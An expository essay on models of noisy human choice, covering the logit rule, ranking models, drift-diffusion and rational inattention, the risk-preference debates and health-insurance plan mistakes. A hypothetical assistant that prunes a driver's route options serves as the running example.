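| 0.5 | 98.2% | 0.04 | 88.1% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.24 | 73.1% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 73.1% | 0.54 | 62.2% | 0.38 |

At a noise scale of 1, removing the ring road raises her chance of taking the motorway from 66.5% to 88.1%, while removing the town road raises it only to 73.1%. The ring road is the better alternative to the motorway, so it accounts for most of her mistakes. But without it, every mistake puts her on the town road, which loses her twice as much, so her average loss is similar in the two cases, at 0.24 without the ring road and 0.27 without the town road.

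At a noise scale of 2, Alice takes the motorway more often if the assistant removes the ring road, but loses less on average if it removes the town road. The removal that gives the lower average loss changes at a noise scale of about 1.13. So in this example, the better removal depends on how noisy Alice's choices are and on whether the aim is to prevent mistakes or to limit the loss from them.

In the original story, the ring road was the only option Alice confused with the motorway, so removing the ring road made her choice perfect. That cannot happen under the logit rule, because Gumbel errors have no upper limit and any option left on the menu has some chance of being chosen.

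### A constant rate of error

A simpler alternative is the constant-error or "tremble" model. Alice knows which route is best, but with some fixed probability she slips and picks one of all the routes at random. To match the 66.5% above, she would have to slip on about half her trips. She would then take each of the other routes on 16.7% of all trips, for an average loss of 0.50.

This model leads to different advice about which route to remove. Alice takes the motorway 75% of the time whichever of the other two routes the assistant removes. Removing the town road halves her average loss to 0.25. Removing the ring road leaves it at 0.50, because she makes fewer mistakes but each one now puts her on the town road, the worse alternative to the motorway.

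Duffy and Smith's line experiment is strong evidence against a constant error rate, because errors became rarer as the difference in length grew. For differences of 1, 3, 7, 11, 20 and 30 pixels, a logit rule with a noise scale of $2.20 gives error rates of 46%, 39%, 26%, 16%, 5% and 1%. All six are within about 4 percentage points of the observed rates, a close fit for a model with one adjustable number.

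The tremble model does better than the logit rule when one option obviously dominates another. In the Zurich experiment, people rarely wavered between a sure 103 tokens and a sure 98. The tremble model can account for this, while the logit rule predicts too many errors. An analyst can combine the two models, using the logit rule for options that involve a trade-off and a small tremble for slips of the hand.

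### Noisy, or nearly indifferent?

The logit rule divides each utility by the noise scale. If Alice's utilities were 4, 2 and 0 and her noise scale were 2, her choice probabilities would be the same as with utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and a noise scale of 1. Analysts therefore can't recover the scale from the choices. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, notes that they commonly set it to 1 and estimate the rest of the formula on that basis.

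The two versions of Alice behave identically, but the one with the larger utilities loses 0.85 per trip instead of 0.42. A driver who takes the motorway two-thirds of the time may have good judgment but care little which route she takes, or she may care a great deal but have poor judgment. An assistant would help her much more in the second case, but we can't tell which case it is from the frequencies alone.

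The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Suppose a navigation company finds that the estimated effects of time, tolls and scenery are all half as large for older drivers as for younger ones. Older drivers might care half as much about all three, or their choices might be twice as noisy. Ratios of effects are safer to compare because the noise scale cancels out. If an extra hour on the road lowers a driver's utility as much as a £12 toll does, that holds however noisy her choices are.

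If the model includes money, the noise scale can also be stated in money, like the $2.20 in the line experiment. But a scale in dollars may still not carry over to another setting. If people's noise were fixed in dollars, doubling the pay per pixel would cut their errors on an 11-pixel difference from 16% to about 3%. Doubling the pay did not make Duffy and Smith's participants more accurate. Their noise was in how they judged length, with a scale of roughly 6.6 pixels, so its equivalent in dollars doubled when the pay per pixel doubled.

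### When caution looks like risk-taking

Confounding noise with utility causes a stranger problem in research on risk. In *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) consider a choice between $5 for sure and a gamble with a 90% chance of $1 and a 10% chance of $60. They use a standard formula in which the utility of m dollars is m^(1−r) / (1−r), or the logarithm of m when r = 1. Here r measures risk aversion, and a person with r = 0 cares only about the average payout. People with r below about 0.19 prefer the gamble, and everyone else prefers the $5.

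The more risk-averse someone is, the less often she should take the gamble. The table shows what the logit rule predicts if the noise scale is 1 for everyone. The middle column gives the sure amount that each person would value as much as the gamble.

| Risk aversion r | Value of the gamble to her | Chance that she takes it over $5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.90 | 87% |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | 22% |
| 2 | $1.11 | 33% |
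| 5 | $1.03 | 44% |

The chance that she chooses the gamble falls until r reaches about 0.75 and then rises again, even though the gamble is worth less and less to her. At r = 5, the utility of $1 is −0.25 and that of $5 is −0.0004. The formula compresses all the utilities into a narrow range while the noise scale stays at 1, so the errors are much larger than the difference in utility between the options, and her chance of choosing either one approaches 50%.

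Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this happens for every pair of gambles in which one is riskier and neither dominates, under the two utility formulas economists use most. An analyst who sees someone take the gamble a third of the time cannot tell whether that person is slightly or extremely averse to risk. The usual estimation method also limits how high anyone's estimated risk aversion can be.

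In a reanalysis of an earlier experiment with 253 participants, the standard model put average risk aversion at 0.66, compared with 0.75 for a model without this flaw. Among the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. In theory the same problem affects estimates of patience, but it made almost no difference in this experiment's data.

The alternative, the random parameter model, places the error in the person's risk aversion instead of in the utilities. Someone whose usual level is 0.75 takes the gamble when her level happens to fall below 0.19, which happens less often the higher her usual level is. The model also rules out choosing a dominated gamble, because no level of risk aversion would favour one. That fits the choice between 103 and 98 tokens, but it doesn't fit the results of Nielsen and Rehbeck, whose participants picked many dominated lotteries.

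Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept the criticism of the standard model but think it goes too far. In their example, two lotteries have the same worst outcome, but one carries a little extra risk in its best outcomes. A moderately cautious person prefers the one without the extra risk. An extremely cautious person looks almost only at the worst outcome, so she is nearly indifferent. Her choices should therefore be close to random, and predicting this is not a flaw in a model.

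They propose keeping the random utility model but measuring the difference between two lotteries in money. In the example above, the gamble is worth $3.07 less than the sure $5 at r = 0.75 and $3.97 less at r = 5, so if errors had a fixed scale in dollars, the more cautious person would be less likely to gamble. This works whenever one option is a sure amount, but not for every pair of risky lotteries.

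Keffert and Schweizer also found that how well the standard model works depends on how the noise scale is treated. When they estimated a separate scale for each person, the estimates of risk aversion mostly agreed with those from better-behaved models. When they assumed a single scale for everybody, the estimates fell in a narrow range. Assuming a single scale is risky for an assistant that serves many users and has only a few choices from each.

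### The red bus and the blue bus

Luce's axiom is too strong in many situations. TU Berlin's *Discussion of modeling assumptions* presents the best-known case, in which a traveller can go by car, by blue bus or by red bus, and the buses are identical except for their colour. Suppose that before the red bus existed, she drove half the time and took the blue bus the other half. The axiom requires the car and the blue bus to remain equally likely when the red bus is added. The red bus is as good as the blue one, so each of the three gets a third, and the buses' combined share rises from a half to two-thirds. But a traveller who doesn't care about colour would still drive half the time.

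Gerard Debreu first raised this objection in 1960, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000). The problem comes from giving each bus an independent error. If the traveller overestimates how long the bus takes, she makes that mistake about both buses.

Correlated errors also limit what an assistant can achieve by removing near-duplicates. Suppose Alice can take the motorway or either of two nearly identical ring roads, with utilities of 2, 1 and 1. The logit rule, which treats her errors about each road as independent, gives the motorway a 57.6% chance of being chosen at a noise scale of 1, and 73.1% once the assistant removes one of the ring roads. If Alice instead makes the same error about both ring roads, she takes the motorway 73.1% of the time whether or not the assistant removes one.

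Several models allow options to share errors. In the nested logit model, similar options have correlated errors, as if the traveller chose first between car and bus and then between the buses. Probit can also include correlated errors, but this makes the calculations harder. The mixed logit model averages the logit rule over groups of people with different tastes, and Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train showed that it can approximate any well-behaved random utility model as closely as desired.

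Jerry Hausman and McFadden proposed a test of whether the plain logit rule is adequate. They suggested estimating the rule once from the full menu and once using only the people who chose one of a smaller set of the options. If the axiom holds, the two sets of estimates should not differ systematically.

Adding a decoy can raise the probability of choosing an option that was already on the menu, but none of these extensions allows for this. In a random utility model, a new option can only lower the probability of choosing each existing option or leave it unchanged.

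### Rankings

An assistant that draws up a shortlist usually ranks the options first, and its ranking can contain errors as well. A random utility model extends to this case easily, since a person or program can sort all the estimates from highest to lowest. With Gumbel errors, the result is the Plackett–Luce model. It amounts to repeated logit choice, in which the ranker picks a first option from the whole menu, then a second from what is left, and so on. For three options, the probability of ranking a first, b second and c third is

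P(a, b, c) = exp(u_a/s) / [exp(u_a/s) + exp(u_b/s) + exp(u_c/s)] × exp(u_b/s) / [exp(u_b/s) + exp(u_c/s)].

The Mallows model, from 1957, does without utilities. It starts from the correct ranking and makes other rankings less likely the more pairs they put in the wrong order:

P(ranking) = exp(−φ × number of wrongly ordered pairs) / Z.

Here φ is the accuracy parameter, and Z is the sum of the exponential terms over all possible rankings, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If φ is zero, all rankings are equally likely, and as φ grows, the probability of the correct one approaches 1. Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, use this model for both a person and an algorithm because it makes theorems easier to prove.

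The table compares the two models for Alice's routes. The Mallows model uses an accuracy of 1, and the Plackett–Luce model uses utilities of 2, 1 and 0 with a noise scale of 1.

| Ranking | Wrong pairs | Mallows | Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, ring, town | 0 | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| Motorway, town, ring | 1 | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Ring, motorway, town | 1 | 17.9% | 21.6% |
| Ring, town, motorway | 2 | 6.6% | 2.9% |
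| Town, motorway, ring | 2 | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Town, ring, motorway | 3 | 2.4% | 2.4% |

The models assign different probabilities only to the two rankings that put the ring road first. After making that mistake, Alice still has to order the motorway and the town road. In the Plackett–Luce model, her accuracy depends on their utility difference, which is 2, so she orders them correctly 88.1% of the time. In the Mallows model, only their order matters. They are neighbours once the ring road is placed, so she orders them correctly 73.1% of the time.

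Both models therefore give the motorway a 66.5% chance of coming first, and a record of which route Alice takes when she has all three could not distinguish them. Their predictions differ when an assistant removes the ring road. In the Mallows model, the probabilities of the three rankings that place the motorway above the town road add up to 84.4%. Under the logit rule, the motorway's chance is 88.1%.

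Alice is right 84.4% of the time if she ranks all three routes in her head and takes whichever of the two on offer she ranked higher, as Donahue and colleagues assume in their basic model. If she instead ranked only the two routes on offer, with the same accuracy, she would be right 73.1% of the time. Under the logit rule, the two procedures give the same probability, because Luce's axiom makes the absent route irrelevant.

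The Mallows model also ignores strength of preference. If the ring road were almost as good as the motorway, with a utility of 1.9, the logit rule would give the motorway 49% and the ring road 44%. The Mallows model would still give them 66.5% and 24.5%, because the order is the same. In the experiments on lines and lotteries, people made more errors when the options were closer, so the model is least realistic when some neighbouring options are nearly equal and others are far apart. Donahue and colleagues therefore also checked their main results numerically in a random utility model with normal errors.

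### One driver who errs, or many with different tastes

McFadden gave the logit rule a basis in economic theory in the 1970s and applied it to urban travel, work for which he shared the 2000 Nobel prize in economics. The psychologists Thurstone and Luce saw an individual's choice as inherently probabilistic, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains. McFadden instead assumed that each individual chooses what is best for her, and treated the randomness as what the analyst doesn't know about her. In Access Magazine, he describes the choice probabilities as the result of a distribution of tastes across people.

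In McFadden's interpretation, the 66.5% is the share of drivers for whom the motorway is best, and the "error" is the part of a driver's taste that the analyst cannot see. The formula and the predicted traffic are the same, but no driver has made a mistake, so the average loss is zero.

Whether removing a route helps depends on what the numbers describe. If they describe Alice's errors, removing the ring road lowers her average loss per trip by 0.19, from 0.42 to 0.24. If they describe a varied population without errors, removing an option can never help anyone. Removing the ring road then takes the best route away from 24.5% of drivers and lowers utility by 0.28 per driver on average. The 0.28 follows from the rule for the highest of several Gumbel estimates. The average utility of the best available route falls from log(e² + e¹ + e⁰) to log(e² + e⁰), apart from a constant that appears in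 both.

To tell which reading is right, the analyst again needs at least two trips by each driver. If all the drivers are like Alice, with independent errors each time, about 51% of them will take the same route twice. If each has a fixed taste and makes no errors, all of them will. The real figure will probably fall in between, and the analyst can then fit a mixed logit model, in which tastes differ between people and each person is also noisy. But the formula is the same whether the remaining noise is error or a taste that varies from day to day.

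## Why is human choice noisy?

The logit rule describes how often Alice takes the wrong route, but not why her estimates change from one morning to the next. Researchers have proposed several causes, which would have different remedies. If Alice stops thinking too soon, more time should help her. If she pays little attention because little is at stake, higher stakes should help. If the calculation is too hard, someone could do it for her.

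A person choosing between options could make errors when taking in the facts, working out what they imply, or acting on the answer. In *Noise in Cognition*, Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues argue that most errors arise in the second step. Printed gambles are hard to misread, yet when people are shown the same two gambles of similar expected value again, they reverse their choice about 25% of the time. In another experiment they describe, people had to combine a series of visual cues to find the right answer, and saw the same series several times. Two-thirds of the noise in their behaviour came from randomness in how they combined the cues.

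### Gathering evidence until there is enough

In the drift-diffusion model, a person collects noisy pieces of evidence about which of two options is better and stops when the total reaches a threshold. The total, x, starts at zero and changes at each step:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + d(u₁ − u₂) + εₜ.

Here u₁ and u₂ are the two utilities, d sets how fast the evidence builds up, and εₜ is a new normal error with variance σ². The person picks the first option if x reaches +B and the second if it reaches −B. When the steps are small, the probability of picking the first option is

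P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2dB(u₁ − u₂)/σ²)).

This is the logit rule for two options with a noise scale of σ²/(2dB), so the noise scale now depends partly on how much evidence the person demands. If she doubles both thresholds, the noise scale halves, but she takes longer to decide. The table assumes that the nearer thresholds give a noise scale of 1 and an average decision time of one second for two equal options.

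| Utility advantage of first option | Nearer thresholds: picks first | Average time | Doubled thresholds: picks first | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 s | 50% | 4.0 s |
| 1 | 73% | 0.9 s | 88% | 3.0 s |
| 2 | 88% | 0.8 s | 98% | 1.9 s |
| 4 | 98% | 0.5 s | 99.97% | 1.0 s |

Close choices are therefore slower and less accurate. Agranov and Ortoleva's participants took longer over the hard pairs, and *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* describes two other studies in which people took longer over closely matched gambles and looked back at them more often. The model also implies that people spend the most time on choices where they have the least to gain. Someone who has compared two routes for several minutes could reasonably conclude that they are about equally good and take either.

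People choosing between lines can see the evidence on the screen, but people choosing between snacks or holidays probably have to get some of it from memory. *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions* compared six patients with amnesia with 14 healthy people. The patients were slower and less consistent with their own earlier ratings when choosing between items, but not when judging the colour of a field of dots.

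### What people look at

In *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) proposed that people discount whichever option they are not looking at. They had 39 hungry participants rate 70 snacks from −10 to 10, then tracked their eyes as they chose between pairs of snacks they had rated zero or higher. As *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice* summarises the result, people more often chose the snack they had looked at for longer, even when they had rated both the same.

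In their model, the average step is d(u₁ − θu₂) while the person looks at the first option and d(θu₁ − u₂) while she looks at the second, where θ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the snacks have utilities of 5 and 4 and θ is 0.3. The evidence moves towards the better snack at a rate of 3.8d while she looks at it, and towards the worse snack at a rate of 2.5d while she looks at that one. If she spends two-thirds of the time looking at the worse snack, the evidence moves towards the worse snack on average.

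Krajbich has since helped to test two further predictions of this model, and both failed. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026) reanalysed data from several food experiments in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*. Because the discount is proportional to value, the last snack a person looks at should predict her choice better when she likes both snacks a lot. It did not in any of the four datasets they checked. The model also implies that when people pick the snack they rated lower, they should have spent unusually long looking at it. Seven datasets showed no such difference.

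Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that people often decide on a snack and then look at it just before pressing the key. This can explain why the last look matches the choice, but not the whole relationship between choice and total looking time. Attention probably affects some choices, because experimenters have changed what people choose by changing how long they see each option. *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making* (Tavares, Perona and Rangel, 2017) reports similar effects in visual judgments. An assistant that displays one option for longer than another may therefore influence the choice.

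### When attention has a cost

In the drift-diffusion model, the person decides only when to stop. Theories of rational inattention assume that she also decides what to learn and how precisely, given that learning has a cost. In 2015 Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay derived a version of the logit rule from this assumption. They supposed that information costs λ per unit, where the units measure how much it reduces her uncertainty. Her best plan is then to pick option i with probability

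P(i) = pᵢ exp(uᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(uⱼ/λ),

where pᵢ is how often she picks that option on average, across all the situations she might face.

Suppose Alice takes route i slightly more often on mornings like this one. She gains its utility, uᵢ. But the more her behaviour on such mornings differs from her average behaviour, the more she has to learn to tell them from other mornings, and this extra learning reduces her gain by λ × log(P(i)/pᵢ). Under the best plan, the net gain is the same for every route she might take. Otherwise she could do better by taking one route a little more often and another a little less. Solving for P(i) gives the formula. If she takes every route equally often on average, the formula becomes the ordinary logit rule with a noise scale of λ.

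The weights pᵢ bias Alice's errors towards the option she usually chooses. Suppose she knows that the motorway is better than the ring road by 1 on 70% of mornings and worse by 1 on the rest, and that λ is 1. Her best plan is to check the traffic so superficially that she takes the motorway on 93% of mornings. The table shows how often she takes the worse route, and what happens if the difference between the routes doubles.

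| Difference between routes | Error when motorway is better | Error when ring road is better | Error overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 83.6% | 26.9% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 30.3% | 11.9% |

When the difference is 1, she would not check at all if the motorway were better on more than about 73% of mornings. None of this is a mistake if we count her time and effort.

Higher stakes reduce error because only the ratio of utility to λ matters. Doubling every utility has the same effect as halving λ, the difficulty of getting information. The formula also handles the red and blue buses, because a traveller who knows the buses are identical has one weight for taking the bus and can split that weight between them in any way.

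In experiments published in 2023, Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh found that people adjust their attention when incentives change, though not quite as this formula predicts. Duffy and Smith's participants looked at the lines for longer when the pay doubled but judged them no more accurately. Higher stakes can make people try harder, but the extra effort improves their choices only if it gives them better information.

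### Imprecise perception of money

People who turn down a favourable gamble over a few dollars appear to dislike risk. The usual explanation is that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, but this effect should be negligible over a few dollars for anyone with ordinary wealth. Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford proposed instead in 2021 that people perceive amounts of money imprecisely, much as they perceive lengths.

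In their model, the mind represents each amount by its logarithm plus a normal error, so people confuse $10 with $11 about as often as $100 with $110. Because this impression is unreliable, a sensible person combines it with what she knows about the amounts that usually come up. Let β be the weight on the impression, between 0 and 1, and let ν be the standard deviation of the error. She then prefers a chance p of winning X to a sure amount C with probability

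P(gamble) = Φ( [log(X/C) − (1/β) log(1/p)] / (ν√2) ).

In the experiment, the gambles had a 58% chance of paying out. A person with a β of 1 would be equally likely to pick either option when the prize was 1.72 times the sure amount, which makes the average payouts equal. For a person with a β of 0.8, the prize would have to be 1.98 times the sure amount. She would usually choose a sure $10 over a 58% chance of $19, even though the gamble pays $11.02 on average. She does this because she pulls her estimates of both amounts towards the same middle value and so underestimates how much larger the prize is, not because she dislikes risk.

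Participants were risk-averse on average, and how often they gambled depended on the ratio of the prize to the sure amount rather than on the size of either, which fits the formula. It also means that multiplying all the amounts by ten should not make people more accurate, whereas rational inattention predicts that it should.

### Doubt about one's own decision

People often doubt that a decision they made was the best one for them. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) call this doubt cognitive uncertainty and measure it in online experiments with more than 3,000 people. In the lottery tasks, participants said how much a lottery was worth to them, then how certain they were that its true value to them was within a $1 window around their answer. They expressed some doubt about more than 80% of these decisions. Those who expressed more doubt also varied their answers more when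 the same problem came up again.

Enke and Graeber's explanation resembles that of Khaw and co-authors. A person works out a rough answer, knows that it is unreliable, and moves it towards an intermediate default. On average,

answer = w × best answer + (1 − w) × default,

where the weight w falls as her thinking becomes noisier.

Someone who cares only about average payouts should value a 10% chance of $25 at $2.50 and a 90% chance at $22.50. If she gives those averages a weight of 0.8 and a default of $12.50 the remaining 0.2, she values the gambles at $4.50 and $20.50 instead. She seems to like risk when a win is unlikely and dislike it when a win is likely, but both errors come from the same doubt, which pulls her valuations toward the default.

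Random guessing can produce the same averages. Suppose four answers in five are exactly right and the fifth is a random amount between $0 and $25. The averages are again $4.50 and $20.50. A random guess about the 10% chance is far more likely to be too high than too low, so the errors do not cancel out and they bias the average in a predictable direction.

In Enke and Graeber's data, the more doubtful people were, the less their valuations of lotteries responded to the probabilities. When people expressed no doubt, the median valuation showed essentially no distortion. The experimenters also made some problems harder by writing the probabilities as algebraic expressions or adding a second stage to the lottery. This increased both doubt and distortion, which is stronger evidence than the correlation alone.

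Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Attenuation*, looked for the same effect well beyond lotteries. They ran 31 experiments with 8,200 people, on topics such as saving, work, fairness and forecasting. In each experiment they varied one relevant fact, such as the wage or the interest rate, usually over eleven rounds. After each decision, participants stated the percentage chance that it was not their best decision.

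In 93% of the experiments, the more uncertain people were, the less their decisions responded to the relevant fact (the 2026 version of the paper gives the same figure). On average, their decisions responded a third less when they thought there was a 50% chance they had chosen wrongly than when they thought there was none. If a confident worker would work 12 extra hours after a pay rise, one who saw a 50% chance of being wrong would work about 8.

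Differences between people explain only part of this effect. It was three-quarters smaller when Enke and colleagues compared more doubtful people with less doubtful ones, so much of it comes from the same person being surer of some decisions than of others. People had little doubt near what the researchers call simple points, such as a wage of zero, where work obviously does not pay. They also responded most strongly to changes near those points.

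In most of these tasks, only the participant could know the best decision, so a weaker response does not prove they made a mistake. But eight experiments had a correct answer, and in those, people responded less than they should have. Enke and colleagues found no such dampening in an experiment where the fact should have made no difference, so their account does not explain why people react to irrelevant details.

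Researchers still disagree about whether stated doubt reliably identifies decisions that people could improve. *Note on When are Decisions Improvable* (2026) responds to a study by Bernheim and co-authors that tested this. One difficulty is that participants asked about their doubt might think the question is about whether the lottery will pay out. The note quotes a comprehension check that separates this from doubt about the decision.

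### Do people dislike risk or difficult sums?

If noisy thinking can look like a taste for risk, some of what economists measure as risk preference may be error. In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested this by removing the risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, they received the contents of one box opened at random. In the "mirror" version, they received the average of all the boxes, which in this example is a certain $22.50. Valuing the mirror at any other amount is a mistake, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

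With lotteries, Oprea found the usual fourfold pattern. People overvalue lotteries with unlikely gains and undervalue those with likely gains. With losses they do the reverse, as if avoiding unlikely losses and gambling on likely ones. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes this as giving too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. But the pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors, which have no probabilities. Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, was about 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns more strongly in mirrors also tended to show them more strongly in lotteries (a correlation of 0.62). Only 14% of participants showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors.

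In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) argue that the experiment confused people. Three-quarters of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median valuation of the mirrors was close to the correct amount, while lottery valuations still followed prospect theory. On the research blog Data Colada, Simonsohn adds that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Confused people tend to answer near the middle of the scale, and that alone produces the fourfold pattern.

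Oprea (2025) responds in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* that the questions were meant to teach participants the rules, and that errors fell sharply as they went along. Even among people who made no errors, the average valuation of the mirrors differed from the correct amount in the direction prospect theory predicts for lotteries. About 75% of the deviations went in that direction, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries remained.

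Both sides can be right about the numbers. In the guessing example above, the average valuation of a 10% chance is $4.50, but the median is $2.50 because most answers are correct. A minority's errors can therefore distort the average while the median stays correct. Oprea's 75% does not rule out guessing either, since someone who picked an amount at random between $0 and $25 would overvalue the 10% mirror nine times in ten.

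A simple choice between $2.50 for sure and a 10% chance of $25 avoids this problem, because guessing only moves the results towards an even split. The evidence from such choices conflicts. According to Simonsohn's post, George Wu found that people treated lotteries and mirrors quite differently, taking more risk with unlikely gains than with likely ones only with lotteries, where the risk was real. Oprea's original paper cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly identical choices between mirrors and between lotteries.

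Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that riskless choices can show these patterns but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky regarded the patterns as irrational and traced them to general features of perception. Wakker thinks complexity helps explain the patterns but does not replace the theory. Oprea has since written, in his *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, that it is "not quite right" to say his paper rejects prospect theory.

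The mirror results show that some people make these errors even when no risk is involved, but they don't show how much of ordinary caution is due to error. So an assistant that sees someone refuse a favourable gamble should not assume that she dislikes risk or that she has miscalculated. It could state the gamble more simply and see whether she still refuses.

### What would reduce the errors?

The four accounts make different predictions about what would help.

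| Account | More time | Higher stakes | Simpler presentation | Fewer options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift-diffusion | Helps if the person keeps gathering evidence | Help if she demands more evidence | Helps if the evidence becomes clearer | Leave fewer comparisons to make |
| Rational inattention | Helps if it makes information cheaper | Help | Helps by making information cheaper | Help only if she might have picked one of those removed |
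| Imprecise perception | Helps if repeated looks average out | No effect if all amounts grow in proportion | Helps if amounts are easier to grasp | Do not sharpen her view of the rest |
| Cognitive uncertainty | Helps if it reduces doubt | Help only if they reduce doubt | Helps | No direct prediction |

Sanborn and colleagues report that people choose less predictably when they have to do another mental task at the same time. But giving them more time to think may not help much. In the simple drift-diffusion model, each piece of evidence has a new error, so the errors gradually cancel out. But according to Sanborn and colleagues, real errors tend to resemble the ones just before them. If Alice misjudges a line in the same way each time she looks, looking again will not correct her.

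When Enke and colleagues increased the incentives tenfold in experiments on doubt, neither people's doubt nor their weak response to the facts changed meaningfully. The usual incentives in these experiments are modest, so higher stakes could still matter for decisions such as buying a house. But the result suggests that people often fail to find their best decision because they don't know how, and that paying them more doesn't teach them.

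Presentation has the best experimental support, because distortions grew when Enke and Graeber made the same kind of problem harder. But making a problem easier may take more than smaller numbers. In one version of his experiment, Oprea replaced the 100 boxes with four, and the pattern persisted. An assistant could do the calculation itself, for example converting a health plan's fees and charges into an expected yearly cost.

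These experiments provide the least evidence about the number of options, since most involve a single decision or a choice between two things. In Duffy and Smith's line experiment, extra lines barely affected how well people told the longest from the second longest. Removing the extra lines would stop people from picking them by mistake, but the closest comparison would remain about as hard.

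## Which mistakes are systematic, and what do they cost?

An assistant can correct for random errors by looking at many of a person's choices. Suppose the motorway is 4 minutes faster than the ring road, and each morning Alice's estimate of the difference is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. She takes the motorway on 66% of mornings, so an assistant that recommends whichever road she takes more often will usually be right. If she also overestimates the motorway's journey time by 6 minutes every morning, she takes it only 42% of the time, and the longer the assistant watches her, the more likely it is to recommend the slower road.

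| Trips on record | Chance of recommending the motorway, random error only | Chance with the 6-minute bias as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 42% |
| 25 | 95% | 21% |
| 101 | 99.9% | 5% |

An assistant could subtract the 6 minutes if it had the actual journey times. It can't infer the error from her choices alone, because a driver who slightly prefers the ring road would make the same ones. Much of the best evidence on systematic errors comes from insurance and investment, where researchers can calculate how much money people lose.

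### Paying $638 to save at most $500

Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2015), in *Do Individuals Make Sensible Health Insurance Decisions?*, studied 23,894 employees of a large American company who chose health insurance for themselves in 2010. The company offered 48 plans from the same insurer. The plans differed only in their premiums and in how they split medical bills between the insurer and the employee. The deductible, the amount an employee pays for care each year before the insurance starts to contribute, could be $350, $500, $750 or $1,000.

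In one pair of otherwise identical plans, the one with a $500 deductible cost $638 more a year in premiums than the one with a $1,000 deductible. The table compares the two plans, counting only that difference in premiums. It uses one of the combinations the company offered, in which the employee, after meeting the deductible, pays 10% of each bill, up to a further $1,500.

| Medical bills in the year | Total with $500 deductible | Total with $1,000 deductible | Extra cost of the lower deductible |
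|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $638 | $0 | $638 |
| $500 | $1,138 | $500 | $638 |
| $1,000 | $1,188 | $1,000 | $188 |
| $5,000 | $1,588 | $1,400 | $188 |
| $50,000 | $2,638 | $2,500 | $138 |

The lower deductible loses money however healthy or ill the employee is. Employees generally pay premiums out of untaxed income, but at the average income tax rate of 19%, the extra $638 in premiums still costs them $517, more than the $500 the lower deductible could save. Before tax, 35 of the 36 plans with a deductible below $1,000 were dominated in this way.

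Most employees (61%) chose a dominated plan, or 55% after allowing for tax. They could have saved an average of $373 a year, about 2% of their income, by choosing the highest-deductible version of the same plan. *Choose to Lose*, the version published in 2017, reports the excess spending as 24% of the premiums of the plans they chose. Over half of the employees earned less than $30,000, and this group was the most likely to choose a dominated plan.

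Since 35 of the 48 plans were dominated, an employee who picked one at random would have had a 73% chance of getting a dominated plan. The fact that a majority chose dominated plans therefore does not by itself show a systematic error. The evidence that the errors were systematic comes from which employees made them, and from three online experiments in which people made hypothetical choices from simpler menus.

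In the first experiment, Bhargava and colleagues tested whether the company's menu was too complicated. Their 2,379 participants did better when they saw all the plans side by side instead of building one feature by feature. Cutting the menu from 12 plans to 4, or stating premiums by the year instead of the month, brought no further improvement. In the simplest version, with four plans that differed only in deductible and annual premium, 66% still chose a dominated plan, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing.

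The second experiment tested whether 624 people understood insurance. After reading a short story about someone's health plan, 71% could not identify its deductible and other basic features, and they were more likely to choose a dominated plan. Warning people that a poor choice could cost them nearly $500 a year did not help. A short tutorial on comparing plans helped, especially for people who had understood least, but 30% to 40% of those who took it still chose a dominated plan.

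The third experiment shows why the errors went in one direction. When the researchers made lower deductibles 25% more or less expensive, the 734 participants responded only modestly. Their own health mattered far more, and those who considered themselves less healthy were much more likely to pay for a lower deductible, even when that plan was dominated. They seem to have reasoned that someone who expects to be ill needs a generous plan, without checking what it cost. In the company's records, older employees and those with chronic conditions also chose dominated plans more often.

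Because so many employees made the same kind of mistake, the same advice would have suited most of them. Bhargava and colleagues calculated that if everyone had been in one particular plan with a $1,000 deductible, about 84% of employees would have saved money or broken even, and the average saving would have been $320. Only 1% had chosen that plan. The calculation assumes that employees would have used the same amount of care and that the company would not have changed its prices.

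### Keeping last year's plan

The following year the company offered the same 48 plans at prices 31% higher on average, and all 36 plans with lower deductibles were now dominated before tax. Employees stayed in their existing plan unless they chose another, and 77% stayed. In the two lowest pay bands 18% switched, compared with 28% of better-paid employees. Economists call this tendency to stay with the current option inertia. It is a systematic error when another option is better by enough to be worth the trouble of switching.

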